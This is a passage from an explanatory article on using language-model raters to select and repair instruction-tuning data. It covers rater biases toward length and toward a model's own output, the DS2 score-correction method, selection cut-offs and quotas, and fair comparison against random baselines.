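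If one model wrote every response in the dataset, self-preference raises all the scores and has little effect on their order. It matters most in a mixed dataset, where it can push text by people and other models out of the selection. In Pombal and colleagues' experiments, a panel of judges from five model families reduced the bias but did not eliminate it. Yang and colleagues tested 20 models on pairs of answers with nearly equal scores. Comparing the answers on one quality at a time cut self-preference by 31.5% on average, which is another reason to ask for a separate score for each criterion.

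### Preference for length

Long responses are often better than short ones because they have room for steps, examples and exceptions. A rater may learn this pattern and then reward length even where it adds nothing. In Ansari and colleagues' data, doubling the length of a medical answer was associated with a gain of 1.31 places in the ranking and 0.59 points on the scale of 0 to 5. They compared answers to the same question and controlled for which model wrote them, but not for content, so the judges may have rewarded more complete answers rather than length itself.

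*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) estimated how an answer's length affects preferences, controlling for citations and for how much each answer contained that the other did not. The data were 12,249 pairs of answers to scientific questions, on which 102 researchers had voted. Length had no clear effect on the researchers' votes. Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 30B strongly preferred longer answers, while Skywork-Critic-70B, a model trained specifically to grade answers, had almost no preference. Adding a one-sentence warning about length bias to the prompt changed at most 3% of any model's decisions, so a developer shouldn't rely on such a warning without checking that it works.

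Some judges prefer answers without padding. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested five judges on answers that had been padded with filler or cut short. Claude slightly preferred the version without filler, and it chose the complete answer over the shortened one 96% of the time. All five judges could recognise a more complete answer, so their preference for length was at least partly justified.

A developer can easily repeat the filler test by taking 50 good responses, adding a few empty sentences to each, and having the rater score both versions. If the padded versions score higher on average, the rater has a length bias. But a rater can pass this test and still overrate fluent responses that are much longer than they need to be.

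Human scores allow a more general test. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on language-model ratings, subtracts the human score from the model's score and fits a line to see how the difference changes with length. In its simulated data, length had a correlation of 0.38 with the human scores and 0.56 with the model's, and the model added 0.23 points for each standard deviation of extra length. A response two standard deviations longer than average would get 0.46 points too many, which the developer can subtract. Fitting the line to the difference is important because a correction based on the model's scores alone would also remove the credit that people give to longer responses. The test cannot detect a bias toward length that the annotators share.

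The biases can be hard to tell apart in a real dataset. When Pang and colleagues selected 10,000 examples from a pool of 300,000, 60% to 70% came from a single source, WizardLM, which made up a third of the pool. Its responses are about six times as long as Alpaca's, and ChatGPT generated the data. WizardLM's examples may have scored highly because they were better, because they were longer, or, when GPT-4o-mini was the rater, because a related model generated them. Human scores for a sample from each source could help separate these explanations.

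### How DS2 estimates the error rates

DS2 tries to correct the scores without any human scores. It starts from a *score transition matrix*, a table of the rater's error rates:

$$T(i,j) = P(\text{given score } j \mid \text{true score } i)$$

Each row shows how the rater scores examples of one true quality. For a perfect rater, $T(i,i)$ would be 1 for every $i$ and every other entry would be 0.

In a hypothetical dataset of 100,000 examples, 40% are good and 60% are bad. The rater calls 10% of the good examples bad and 30% of the bad examples good.

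| | Rated good | Rated bad | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly good | 36,000 | 4,000 | 40,000 |
| Truly bad | 18,000 | 42,000 | 60,000 |
| Total | 54,000 | 46,000 | 100,000 |

The rater labels 54% of the dataset good, and a third of those examples are bad. The developer sees only the bottom row, which many combinations of error rates could produce.

Pang and colleagues get the missing information from similar examples. An embedding model turns each example into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts of similar meaning. The researchers then find each example's two nearest neighbours and assume that all three examples have the same true score and that the rater's errors on them are independent. The three ratings will usually match if the rater is reliable and often differ if it makes many random errors.

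In the two-level case, let $p$ be the share of good examples, $a$ the chance that a good one is rated good, and $b$ the chance that a bad one is. The shares of single examples, pairs and triples in which every score is "good" are

$$m_1 = pa + (1-p)b = 0.54$$
$$m_2 = pa^2 + (1-p)b^2 = 0.378$$
$$m_3 = pa^3 + (1-p)b^3 = 0.3078$$

The developer can count all three in the data, and three equations are enough for three unknowns. Solving them starts with the sum and the product of $a$ and $b$:

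$$a + b = \frac{m_3 - m_1 m_2}{m_2 - m_1^2} = \frac{0.10368}{0.0864} = 1.2, \qquad ab = 1.2\,m_1 - m_2 = 0.27$$

The two numbers with this sum and product are 0.9 and 0.3. If we assume that the rater calls good examples good more often than it calls bad examples good, $a$ is 0.9 and $b$ is 0.3, and the first equation gives $p = 0.4$. The program has recovered the error rates without knowing the true quality of any example. DS2 solves the same kind of equations for its six levels, 0 to 5.

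### How DS2 replaces suspect scores

The matrix shows how many scores are wrong but not which ones. If $N_i$ examples received score $i$, the expected number of errors among them is

$$N_i\left(1 - \frac{T(i,i)\,P(\text{true score } i)}{P(\text{given score } i)}\right)$$

For the examples rated good, this is $54{,}000 \times (1 - 0.9 \times 0.4/0.54) = 18{,}000$. For those rated bad, it is 4,000.

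To find likely errors, DS2 compares each example's score with its neighbours' scores. Suppose an example has a 5, and of its ten nearest neighbours seven have a 3, two have a 4 and one has a 5. DS2 uses cosine similarity to measure how well each possible score matches these neighbours. Here, that is the number of neighbours with the score divided by $\sqrt{7^2 + 2^2 + 1^2} = 7.35$, so the 5 gets 1/7.35, or 0.14, and the 3 gets 0.95. DS2 then ranks all the examples with the same score by how well that score matches their neighbours. It treats the worst matches as errors, up to the expected number of errors, and suggests the best-matching score as a replacement, which would be a 3 in this example.

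Replacing every suspect score would narrow the range of scores, because the neighboring examples of one with an unusual score nearly always have more common scores. DS2 therefore repeats the procedure and limits replacements based on how consistently it flags an example and suggests the same new score.

### What correction did for the trained models

Pang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on 10,000 examples selected using either the original or the corrected ratings, and averaged its scores on five benchmarks. Correction raised the average from 60.2 to 61.4 when GPT-4o-mini rated the data, from 59.2 to 60.2 when Llama-3.1-8B did, and from 60.7 to 61.1 when Mistral-7B did.

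The gain for GPT-4o-mini comes mostly from GSM, a set of mathematics problems, where the score rose from 62.0 to 67.5. Two of the other four scores went up and two went down, and without GSM the average would have risen by about 0.1 points. The GSM test had 200 questions, so the gain is 11 more correct answers, which could easily be luck.

The wider set of results is more convincing. The team also applied the corrected scores to the selection methods of AlpaGasus and Deita, and trained a second base model, Mistral-7B. Three selection methods (including DS2 itself), two base models and three raters give 18 comparisons. Correction raised the average in 15, lowered it in two and left it unchanged in one. The comparisons are far from independent because they share ratings and benchmarks, but correction probably does help a little. It is still unclear whether it would help with a strong current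 rater.

None of this shows that the corrected scores are more accurate. Pang and colleagues report that neighbours agreed more often after correction. For the Llama rater, the share of examples within about one point of their neighbours rose from 58.3% to 78.8%. But copying scores from neighbours makes them agree more even if the scores are no more accurate. *Reclaiming Low-Quality Instruction Data with Rule-Guided LLM Reconstruction* reuses the procedure and describes its results as estimates, without independent verification.

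### When neighbours mislead

Some neighbouring examples deserve the same score. In the DS2 data, three requests for three applications of artificial intelligence are nearly identical, as are their answers, but GPT-4o-mini scored them 4, 3 and 1. Bringing those scores together would improve the ratings.

Correctness is different, because one word can decide it. "The capital of Tanzania is Dodoma" and "The capital of Tanzania is Dar es Salaam" would most likely be close neighbours. Suppose the rater has correctly given nine right answers about capitals a 5 and one wrong answer a 1. DS2 will treat the 1 as an outlier and may wrongly raise it to 5.

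Pang and colleagues acknowledge this problem, but reply that their scores also reflect rarity and informativeness, and that a few bad neighbours have little effect on averages over the whole dataset. The point about averages is fair for the matrix, but the replacement step works on individual examples, where one bad set of neighbours is enough to cause an error. The point about rarity and informativeness implies that the method works best when correctness counts for little in the score. A developer with a separate accuracy score should probably leave that score uncorrected.

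Correction may also lower rare high scores that were accurate. After correction, the DS2 data had fewer high scores and many more 3s, because examples with a 5 are rare and usually have neighbours with a 3. Some of those 5s were surely too generous, but others may have belonged to the excellent examples the developer was looking for.

The assumption of independent errors matters most when errors are systematic. Suppose the rater from the two-level case always makes the same mistake on all three neighbours. Then 54% of single examples, 54% of pairs and 54% of triples are rated good, so $a + b = 1$ and $ab = 0$, which gives $a = 1$, $b = 0$ and $p = 0.54$. DS2 would estimate that the rater makes no errors and that 54% of the examples are good. If a rater overrates every long response on a topic, or accepts the same outdated fact in ten similar examples, the neighbours' scores are wrong in the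 same way, and their agreement makes them look correct. DS2 therefore mainly corrects scattered errors, much as averaging does, and can't be expected to remove the biases described above.

### Correcting with human scores

Annotators can estimate the same error rates without any assumption about neighbours. In a random sample of 250 examples from the two-level dataset, about 100 would be good and 150 bad. If the annotators are right, the estimated error rates would be 10% for the good examples and 30% for the bad ones, with margins of about 6 and 7 percentage points.

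*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses such rates to correct the share of items that a model calls good. If $\hat p$ is that share, $q_1$ the chance that a good item is rated good, and $q_0$ the chance that a bad item is rated bad, the corrected share is

$$\hat\theta = \frac{\hat p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1} = \frac{0.54 + 0.70 - 1}{0.70 + 0.90 - 1} = 0.40$$

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the formula becomes unstable when the model is weak. With $q_0$ and $q_1$ both at 0.55, the denominator is 0.1, and an error of one point in $\hat p$ becomes an error of ten points in the result.

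A simpler method, prediction-powered inference, corrects the rater's figure for the whole dataset by subtracting its average error on the human-scored sample. If the rater labels 54% of the sample good and the annotators label 40% good, the developer subtracts 14 percentage points. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) shows that this estimate is unbiased for samples of any size. It can still be very imprecise. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) cites evidence that the method may do worse than the human scores alone when there are very few of them, and the paper's software requires at least 15 human scores.

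Both formulas give the number of good examples in the dataset but don't identify them. An overall correction can also add little. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) compared judges' scores with workers' ratings and found that calibration made the average error small, but using a constant instead of the judge's scores did about as well.

To improve the ranking, the developer has to find where the rater makes errors. With 250 human scores, the developer can compare the rater's average error for long and short responses, for different authors, and for facts from before and after the training cut-off, and then adjust each group's ratings separately. If individual errors have a standard deviation of 1 point, the average for a group of 50 has a 95% margin of error of about 0.3 points, which is small enough to reveal a serious bias. For a group of five, the margin is about 0.9 points, so rare problems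 need their own sample.

Human scores can also show whether DS2's correction is worth using. The developer can draw 100 examples whose scores DS2 changed, have annotators score them without seeing the old or new score, and check which is closer to the annotators' scores. If the old scores are closer for examples that DS2 lowered from 5 to 3, the developer should keep the original 5s.

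## Selecting the examples, and what selection can spoil

No matter how carefully the developer corrects the scores, some errors remain. An error of half a point does harm only if it moves an example across the cutoff for keeping it, so the damage depends on where the developer sets the cutoff.

### Cut-offs and top fractions

The simplest rule is a fixed cut-off, such as the accuracy score of 4.5 that Chen and colleagues used for AlpaGasus. It suits a developer who wants a minimum standard and does not mind how many examples meet it. That number is hard to predict. A cut-off of 4.5 kept 18% of Alpaca, 20% of Dolly (about 15,000 examples by contributors at the software company Databricks) and 26% of the version of Alpaca with GPT-4's answers. The number is also hard to adjust, because the scores come in half-point steps. Lowering the cut-off to 4.0 more than quadrupled the Alpaca selection,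 and no cut-off gives a size in between.

A cut-off borrowed from another rater or dataset can keep far too many or too few examples. It helps to first count the examples at each score level and read a few from just above and below the proposed cut-off. If one level holds half the dataset, averaging several ratings per example can split that level.

Taking the top fraction by score fixes the size instead. A developer who asks for the best 10% gets that many, whether 2% of the dataset is good or 90%. Ties can also skew the selection. To get 20,000 examples from Alpaca, the developer would take the 9,229 that scored at least 4.5 and then need 10,771 of the 30,000 or so that scored 4.0. Software that sorts by score alone may take these in file order, so a single source could fill all the remaining places. The developer should check the lowest score selected, because a smaller set is better if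 that score is poor. If many examples share that score, choosing among them at random is safer than taking them in file order.

The best fraction to keep depends on the quality of the extra examples that a larger fraction would include. Ge and colleagues trained LLaMA-7B on the top 1,000 Alpaca examples by their scorer, then on the top 2,000, and so on up to 42,000. Performance was close to its best with 1,000 and generally fell as the set grew. But Chen and colleagues found that models trained on a random 3,000 or 6,000 of their 9,229 examples did worse than the model trained on all of them. The two results are compatible because Ge and colleagues could enlarge their set only by adding lower-scoring examples.

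### What an imperfect rater can deliver

A stricter selection improves quality only as far as the scores follow quality. Suppose that scores and true quality are both normally distributed, with a correlation of $r$, and measure both in standard deviations from their averages. An example with score $s$ then has an expected quality of $rs$. If the developer keeps the top fraction $p$, the average quality of the kept examples is

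$$r\,\frac{\varphi(z)}{p}$$

where $z$ is the score that a fraction $p$ of the examples exceed and $\varphi$ is the normal density. For the top 10%, $z$ is 1.282 and $\varphi(z)/p$ is 1.755. A perfect rater would raise average quality by 1.755 standard deviations, a rater with $r = 0.5$ by 0.88, and one with $r = 0.3$ by 0.53. A rater with $r = 0.5$ keeps only about a third of the examples that are truly in the best tenth, and a rater with $r = 0.3$ about a fifth. A lottery would keep a tenth.

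The same formula applies to anything else that correlates with the score. Suppose length has a correlation of 0.6 with the score and none with quality. The top 10% of examples by score are then 0.6 × 1.755 = 1.05 standard deviations longer than average, with no gain in quality from the extra length.

| Share kept | Gain in quality, $r = 0.5$ | Gain in quality, $r = 0.3$ | Extra length |
|---|---|---|---|
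| 50% | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.48 |
| 10% | 0.88 | 0.53 | 1.05 |
| 1% | 1.33 | 0.80 | 1.60 |

Stricter selection increases both the gain in quality and the bias toward length, because both are fixed multiples of the kept examples' average score. With $r = 0.5$, the kept examples gain 0.6 standard deviations in length for every 0.5 in quality, however strict the selection is.

As selection gets stricter, the effect on short examples grows much faster than the averages suggest. If the developer keeps half the dataset, an example one standard deviation longer than average is 3.4 times as likely to be selected as one that is one standard deviation shorter than average. The ratio rises to 21 when the developer keeps the top 10%, and to about 120 for the top 1%. A strict selection can therefore have hardly any short answers even if the same bias would make a lenient selection only slightly wordy. These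 numbers are only a rough guide, because real scores are not normally distributed and a ceiling effect would further reduce the gain from strict selection.

*Train on Validation (ToV)* (Jain, Montanari and Sasoglu, 2025) offers one remedy for length bias, though its scores favour short examples rather than long ones. It scores examples without a rater, by training a model briefly on a small sample of the target task and measuring how much the loss on each candidate example changes. Short examples tend to score higher because an average over a few tokens varies more. The researchers therefore sorted the examples by length into ten bins of equal size and took the same number of top scorers from each.

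This also works for a rater that favours long responses. In the calculation above, comparing only examples of the same length removes the effect of length from the scores. Their correlation with quality rises from 0.5 to $0.5/\sqrt{1 - 0.6^2} = 0.625$, and the gain from the top 10% rises from 0.88 to 1.10. Ten bins should achieve most of this improvement. But if longer responses in the dataset really are better, taking equal numbers from each bin will exclude some of the best examples, so it is worth using human scores to check whether they are.

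### When a kind of task disappears

If a rater gives lower scores to poems, translations or programs, filtering by score can remove nearly all of them. Chen and colleagues suspected that this had happened to code in AlpaGasus. They had GPT-4 compare a model trained on the 9,229 selected examples with one trained on all of Alpaca, using questions that covered 29 skills. The first model did as well or better on 22 skills but had no advantage on the other seven, which included writing code. They then counted the training examples that mentioned Python, Java, C++ or C#. Filtering had reduced these from 718 to 85, a cut of 88.16%, compared with 82.25% for the whole dataset. They concluded that this imbalance had weakened AlpaGasus's coding.

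The imbalance is too large to be explained by chance. If coding examples had been kept at the average rate, about 127 would have remained, and chance would rarely move that number by more than 20. Its effect on the models' coding is much less certain. The test had 218 questions, or seven or eight per skill on average, so a few verdicts could decide the result for a skill. Chen and colleagues also tested the models on the coding benchmark HumanEval and found no such weakness.

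| Training data | 7B model | 13B model |
|---|---|---|
| All 52,002 examples | 11.69% | 15.74% |
| 9,229 selected | 12.20% | 15.86% |
| 9,229 random | 11.59% | 15.24% |

HumanEval has 164 problems, so the differences in score between models of the same size amount to about one problem. The random set would have had about 127 coding examples, and models trained on it did no better than those trained on the selected set, which had 85. The explanation could be tested directly by putting 42 of the rejected coding examples back and training again.

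The removal rate doesn't show that ChatGPT was unfair to code, because the model that wrote Alpaca's answers may have got more of the coding questions wrong, in which case the filter was right to remove them. Someone who can program would have to read a sample of the 633 rejected examples to find out. The keywords are also a crude way to identify coding examples, since "Java" appears in "JavaScript" and a request for a database query may contain none of them.

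An average over several tests can fail to show a loss of coverage. Pang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on the 10,000 longest conversations in their pool of 300,000, and it scored 23.0 on TydiQA, a test of question answering in many languages. It had scored 23.3 without any tuning, and it scored 61.1 when trained on 10,000 random examples instead. On the other four benchmarks, all in English, the longest conversations gave a slightly higher average than the random ones, 57.2 against 56.5, so a developer who tested only in English would have picked the longest conversations.

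The cause could be a lack of other languages in the selection, or long-winded answers. TydiQA compares the model's words with a short reference answer, so extra words lower the score. Counting the examples in each language before and after selection would help separate these explanations. The same count is useful for subjects and dialects. A rater that scores clarity could easily mark down a dialect's grammar as bad writing.

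### Quotas and clusters

The developer might set a quota for each kind of task, such as the top 10%, so that programs are compared only with other programs. A rater that is equally harsh on all programs then doesn't affect which programs are kept. However, the developer has to fill the quota even when a kind has few good examples. If the lowest accepted score is much lower for programs than for other tasks, annotators should check whether the programs are bad or the rater is harsh. If the programs are bad, the developer can reduce the quota and look for better programs.

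Ge and colleagues' method, CaR (Clustering and Ranking), selects examples by score and adds a small quota that requires no task labels. The k-means algorithm groups examples with similar embeddings, the lists of numbers that DS2 also uses, into clusters. The researchers set the number of clusters to $\sqrt{n/2}$ for $n$ examples, which gives 161 for Alpaca. They take the 1,000 examples with the highest scores, add the best one from each cluster, and remove duplicates.

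That makes 1,161 choices, but the final set has only 1,017 examples, so the best examples of 144 clusters were already among the top 1,000 and the quota added just 17. Ge and colleagues report that adding one example per cluster improved the trained model, and that adding many more made it worse. With only 17 examples added, the improvement could easily be random variation between training runs. It also suggests that the scorer's top 1,000 already covered most kinds of task.

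Their separate test of diversity changes the data much more. They trained three models on 160 examples each, taking the best example from each of 160 clusters, the best two from each of 80, or the best four from each of 40. A judge then compared the models' answers with reference answers on two sets of questions.

| Training data | Wins, Self-Instruct (252 questions) | Wins, Vicuna (80 questions) |
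|---|---|---|
| 160 clusters × 1 | 59.5% | 23.8% |
| 80 clusters × 2 | 52.4% | 18.8% |
| 40 clusters × 4 | 48.4% | 20.0% |

Covering all 160 clusters worked best on both test sets. The differences on Self-Instruct are large enough to take seriously, but those on Vicuna amount to only a few questions. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that they could not hold quality constant across the three training sets. Each additional kind of task also probably matters more in a set of 160 examples than in one of 10,000.

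A quota for each cluster can fail to preserve the kinds of examples the developer wants to keep. An embedding may put a poem about the sea next to a factual question about tides, and if the question has the higher score, the quota won't prevent the poem from being dropped. Reading ten examples from a few clusters is enough to see whether the clusters group texts by task or by topic.

### Unusual examples and random ones

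In DS2, Pang and colleagues measure variety separately for each example, as its distance from its nearest neighbours in the embedding. They sort the examples by corrected score, sort those with the same score by distance, largest first, and fill the training set from the top. Distance therefore affects only which examples are chosen from the last score level needed to fill the set. If 6,000 examples had a 5 and 20,000 had a 4, a selection of 10,000 would contain all the 5s and the 4,000 most unusual 4s.

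An example can be unusual because it is original or because it is garbled. DS2's score correction is least reliable for unusual examples because it relies on their neighbours, which are far away. In Pang and colleagues' experiments, selecting by distance alone did no better than random selection. The 10,000 examples farthest from their ten nearest neighbours gave an average of 57.3 over the five benchmarks, and random selection gave 57.4. A developer who uses DS2 should read some of the most unusual examples it selects and, if many are garbled, remove the most extreme ones before selecting again.

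Mixing high-scoring examples with random ones protects variety without requiring a definition of it. Jain and colleagues chose half their training set by highest score and half at random. This mixture gave better results than high scores alone in three of five instruction-tuning set-ups and worse results in the other two. They suggest that random examples can help by adding variety and, in their method, by keeping the scores accurate. Those scores estimate how much an example helps when it is added to a random set, so they become less accurate when the rest of the set is far from random. Only the first reason applies to a rater's quality scores.

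Filling half the set with random examples halves the gain in quality, from 0.88 standard deviations to 0.44 for a rater with $r = 0.5$, because random examples are of average quality. It also halves the extra length, from 1.05 to 0.53. If 10% of the dataset's answers are wrong, about 10% of the random half will be wrong. Reading a sample from each half will show how serious these errors are. Drawing the random half only from examples that pass a minimum accuracy score should remove some of the errors while keeping most of the variety.

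### Data that are already good

All these rules need scores that separate better examples from worse ones. Even strong raters could not produce such scores for the version of Alpaca with GPT-4's answers. The small scorer in CaR seems to have had the same problem, because training on the subset it selected produced a worse model than training on the full set. Ge and colleagues argue that the examples were too uniformly good for the scorer to separate, so its selection was close to random. On the original Alpaca, training on 1,017 random examples had also produced a worse model than training on the full set.

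Chen and colleagues did better on the same data with a more lenient selection that kept 13,721 examples, about a quarter of the set. Their model was roughly as good as one trained on the full set and clearly better than one trained on as many examples chosen at random.

*T-SHIRT* (Fu, Hamman and Dutta, 2025) tested selections of 5% of this dataset, about 2,600 examples, on newer base models and averaged the results over eight benchmarks.

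| Training data | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Full set | 42.23 | 52.50 |
| Random 5% | 42.99 | 49.70 |
| 5% selected by DS2 | 45.54 | 55.92 |
| 5% selected by Deita | 45.55 | 56.04 |
| 5% with the longest responses | 46.82 | 56.88 |

DS2 and Deita both beat the full set, unlike CaR. Their lead over random selection is less certain, because for Qwen it comes almost entirely from the math problems in GSM8k, where the model trained on random examples scored 33 and the DS2 and Deita models scored over 82. Without GSM8k, the Qwen averages are 52.1 for random selection and 52.2 for both DS2 and Deita. For Llama, a lead of about one to two points remains. For both models, selecting the examples with the longest responses gave a higher average than either rating method, and it requires no rater.

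Trimming good data can therefore help, but it is unclear whether a rater should choose what to cut. If most scores are at the top of the scale and annotators find little wrong with the rejected examples, the developer can remove the few clear errors and keep the rest. If the set still has to be smaller, a random sample and the longest responses are both worth testing against the rater's selection.

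### Repairing rejected examples

Some rejected examples need only a small change. One Alpaca instruction asks the model to classify a banana as animal or vegetable, and the response is "Animal: No, it's a vegetable." ChatGPT gave it 2.0 for accuracy, explaining that the response had called the banana an animal. Shortening the response to "Vegetable" would fix the example.

*Reclaiming Low-Quality Instruction Data with Rule-Guided LLM Reconstruction* tries repair on a large scale, starting with 123,786 examples that scored 0 to 2 after DS2's correction. The researchers grouped similar examples, picked representatives, and had GPT-4o-mini combine them into new ones, so that material from one example could fill gaps in another. GPT-4o-mini then checked whether each new example kept the important information, asked a clear question, gave enough context and answered directly. When a check failed,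 a fixed rule added the matching repair instruction to the prompt and the model tried again, with at most three attempts in each round of checks. This produced 54,888 new examples.

The team compared them with other training sets on five benchmarks.

| Training data | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Low-scored examples, unchanged | 45.7 | 51.8 |
| Low-scored examples, rewritten one by one | 46.1 | 52.7 |
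| Low-scored examples, combined without checks | 45.6 | 51.9 |
| Low-scored examples, combined and repaired | 52.2 | 57.4 |
| High-scored examples | 50.3 | 56.0 |
| Full set | 48.7 | 56.8 |

Neither rewriting the examples one by one nor combining them without the checks helped much. The full procedure gave the highest averages, ahead of even the high-scored examples. That lead depends on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common misconceptions. On the other four benchmarks, the high-scored examples were slightly ahead for Mistral (53.1 against 52.9), and the full set was ahead for Llama (60.8 against 59.9).

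Of 30 repaired examples that the team read alongside their sources, only 14 passed every criterion, and 12 had answers that were unfaithful to the source or inconsistent. GPT-4o-mini did the rating, the combining and the checking, so an error it cannot recognise may survive all three steps. A different model should rate the repaired examples, and people should read a sample.

This kind of repair would not restore lost coding examples. The team filtered out code, tables and formulas that depend on their exact format, and the published totals suggest that this step removed about 46,000 low-scored examples. For code, it makes more sense to keep the question, have a strong model write a new answer, and run tests on it.

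Some rejected examples may have needed no repair. Llama averaged 57.0 when trained on the 54,888 longest low-scored examples, unchanged, which is close to the result for the repaired ones. Mistral averaged only 42.7 with the same selection, so length is not a dependable way to find examples that need no repair.

### Checks before training

A developer can detect most of these problems before paying for a training run. Simple counts before and after selection show whether length, task mix or source has shifted. Reading 100 rejected examples takes a few hours. If 20 of them are good, the share of good examples among all those rejected is probably between 12% and 28%.

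Comparing two raters' selections is also easy, but the overlap can mislead. Suppose that each rater's scores have a correlation of 0.5 with quality and that their errors are independent. Their top 10% selections will then share only about 19% of their examples, compared with 10% for two random selections. If both raters also favour length as strongly as in the earlier calculation, the overlap rises to about 40%, although neither rater has become better at recognising quality. High overlap is therefore reassuring only if the shared examples are not simply the longest, while low overlap means that the training set depends heavily on the choice of rater.

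| Check | Warning sign | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Length before and after selection | Short answers have almost disappeared | Select within length bins |
| Task mix, including languages and subjects | One kind has lost far more than the average share | Read the rejected examples of that kind, then consider a quota |
| Source before and after selection | One source supplies most of the set | Compare human scores for each source |
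| 100 rejected examples, read by hand | Many are good or need only a small repair | Relax the selection, or repair them |
| Overlap between two raters' choices | Little more than chance, or mostly long examples | Have people score the examples on which the raters differ, and check for a shared bias |

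## Whether training on top-rated examples gives a better model

Once the selected set passes these checks, the developer can train on it and see whether the model improves. Published results are mixed, partly because researchers compare their models with different alternatives, some of which are easy to beat.

### What a fair test needs

A model trained on top-rated examples is usually compared with one trained on the whole pool. A fair test also includes a random baseline, a model trained with the same settings on the same number of examples drawn at random from that pool. Without this baseline, beating the full-pool model doesn't show that the ratings helped, because a random subset might have done as well. In Pang and colleagues' experiments for DS2, training on 10,000 random examples gave an average of 57.4 over five benchmarks, close to the 57.7 from training on the full pool of 300,000.

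A rater that gives higher scores to long responses will select a training set with more text, and the extra text may help by itself. To control for this, the developer can count the selected examples in each length range and draw the same number at random from that range of the pool. If the selected set has 3,000 responses of 200 to 400 tokens, so does this length-matched baseline. Researchers more often use the longest examples in the pool as the baseline. That comparison shows whether selecting by length would have worked as well as using the rater, but not whether the ratings reflect anything besides length.

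Luck matters too. Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale*, drew 10,000 random examples from the same pool five times and tuned Llama 3 8B on each draw. The five models' averages ranged from 51.6 to 54.0, with a standard deviation of about 0.92 points. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, give a standard formula for how many runs a comparison needs. To have a 90% chance of detecting a true difference of $\Delta$ points at the 5% significance level, when single runs have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, each training method needs about

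$$n = 2\left(\frac{3.24\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

runs. With $\sigma$ at 0.92, a difference of 3 points takes two runs of each method, and a difference of 1 point takes 18. Few groups can afford 36 runs for one comparison, so a published lead of a point or less means little unless it recurs across models and datasets.

The training data must also exclude the test questions. *OpenDataArena* traced the sources of public datasets and found one that included the mathematics benchmark Omni-MATH and another that included the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench. A rater could easily give such examples high scores, since they are hard, well-written questions with careful answers. The selected set would then contain more of them than a random set, and the model trained on it would do better on those benchmarks without being more capable.

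Finally, neither the rater nor a model from its family should decide which trained model is better. Many early experiments broke this rule.

### The early results

Chen and colleagues' 2023 AlpaGasus experiment did much to popularize rating. The team tuned LLaMA models with 7 and 13 billion parameters on the 9,229 Alpaca examples that had passed ChatGPT's accuracy cut-off. This cut training time for the smaller model from 80 minutes to 14. GPT-4 then compared the models' answers to four sets of test questions, with each pair presented in both orders. It rated AlpaGasus above both a model trained on all of Alpaca and one trained on about 9,000 random examples.

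Three people also compared the 13-billion-parameter AlpaGasus with the model trained on all of Alpaca, using 160 questions. By majority vote, AlpaGasus won 63 times, lost 33 times and tied 64 times. If the two models were equally good, a split at least this uneven among the 96 decided questions would occur about three times in a thousand. So people preferred AlpaGasus, but they did not compare it with the model trained on random examples. The comparisons with that model come from benchmark scores and from GPT-4, which belongs to the same model family as the rater.

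AlpaGasus had only a small advantage over the random baseline on benchmarks. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of knowledge, it scored one to two points higher than that baseline and about two points lower than the model trained on all of Alpaca. On HumanEval, its lead over the random baseline was negligible. The experiment had no length-matched baseline, although ChatGPT had marked down correct answers for being brief. The experiment showed that a model could do without four-fifths of Alpaca, but it is less clear how much of that was due to ChatGPT's judgment of accuracy.

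Xu and colleagues measured the effect of each step of LIFT separately. In the coding experiment, adding newly generated examples raised the HumanEval score from 0.409 to 0.534. The rating step raised it about a fourteenth as much, from 0.541 to 0.550, which is a gain of about 1.5 of the 164 problems. The standard error of a single score on a test this size is nearly 4 percentage points, so the rating step may have had no effect.

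On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the rating step helped more, raising the score from 0.456 to 0.490. But Xu and colleagues did not compare either step with removing the same number of examples at random. Their selection also gave a bonus for length, so even the TruthfulQA gain can't be credited to GPT-4's ratings with any confidence.

Pang and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini's ratings against a random baseline in 2024. Training on the highest-scoring examples gave an average of 58.1, 0.7 points above random selection and 0.4 above the full pool. These gains are much smaller than the spread among Xia and colleagues' random draws. The full DS2 procedure, which corrects the scores and favours unusual examples, reached 61.4. Its lead of 4 points over random selection is harder to attribute to chance, but it is evidence for the whole procedure rather than for the raw ratings. Training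 on the longest conversations gave a worse average than random selection, so length alone does not explain the lead.

Selecting data by raw ratings can also produce worse models than selecting it at random, as Liu and colleagues found when they used ChatGPT's direct scores.

### When the judge shares the rater's tastes

Suppose the rater gives higher scores to responses that begin by restating the question. A model trained on the top-rated examples then learns to restate questions. A judge with the same preference will rate this model above the random baseline, even if restating the question helps nobody. The evaluation is circular because it rewards the model for learning the rater's preference.

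The effect can be large. Say two models are equally correct, but the model trained on selected examples uses the favoured style in 70% of its answers and the random baseline in 30%. If the two models' choices of style are independent, only the first model uses it in 49% of comparisons, only the second in 9%, and both or neither in 42%. A judge that picks the favoured style 80% of the time when the answers differ in style, and otherwise picks at random, will prefer the first model in

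$$0.49 \times 0.8 + 0.09 \times 0.2 + 0.42 \times 0.5 = 0.62$$

or 62% of comparisons. A random baseline doesn't solve this problem, since the random examples contain less of what the judge likes. More test questions would only make the misleading result look more certain.

*Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (Ivison, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) includes a case where judging by a language model and scoring against reference answers gave opposite results. IFD, one of the selection methods tested, compares how hard a response is for a model to predict with and without the instruction. Ivison and colleagues tuned one Llama 2 7B model on examples selected by IFD and others on random examples drawn evenly from the pool's sources. On AlpacaEval, where a language model judges the answers, the IFD model scored 57.4 and the random baseline 43.2. On SQuAD, a reading test with reference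 answers, the IFD model scored 17.0 and the baseline 87.9. Ivison and colleagues note that training on text from GPT models tends to raise AlpacaEval scores.

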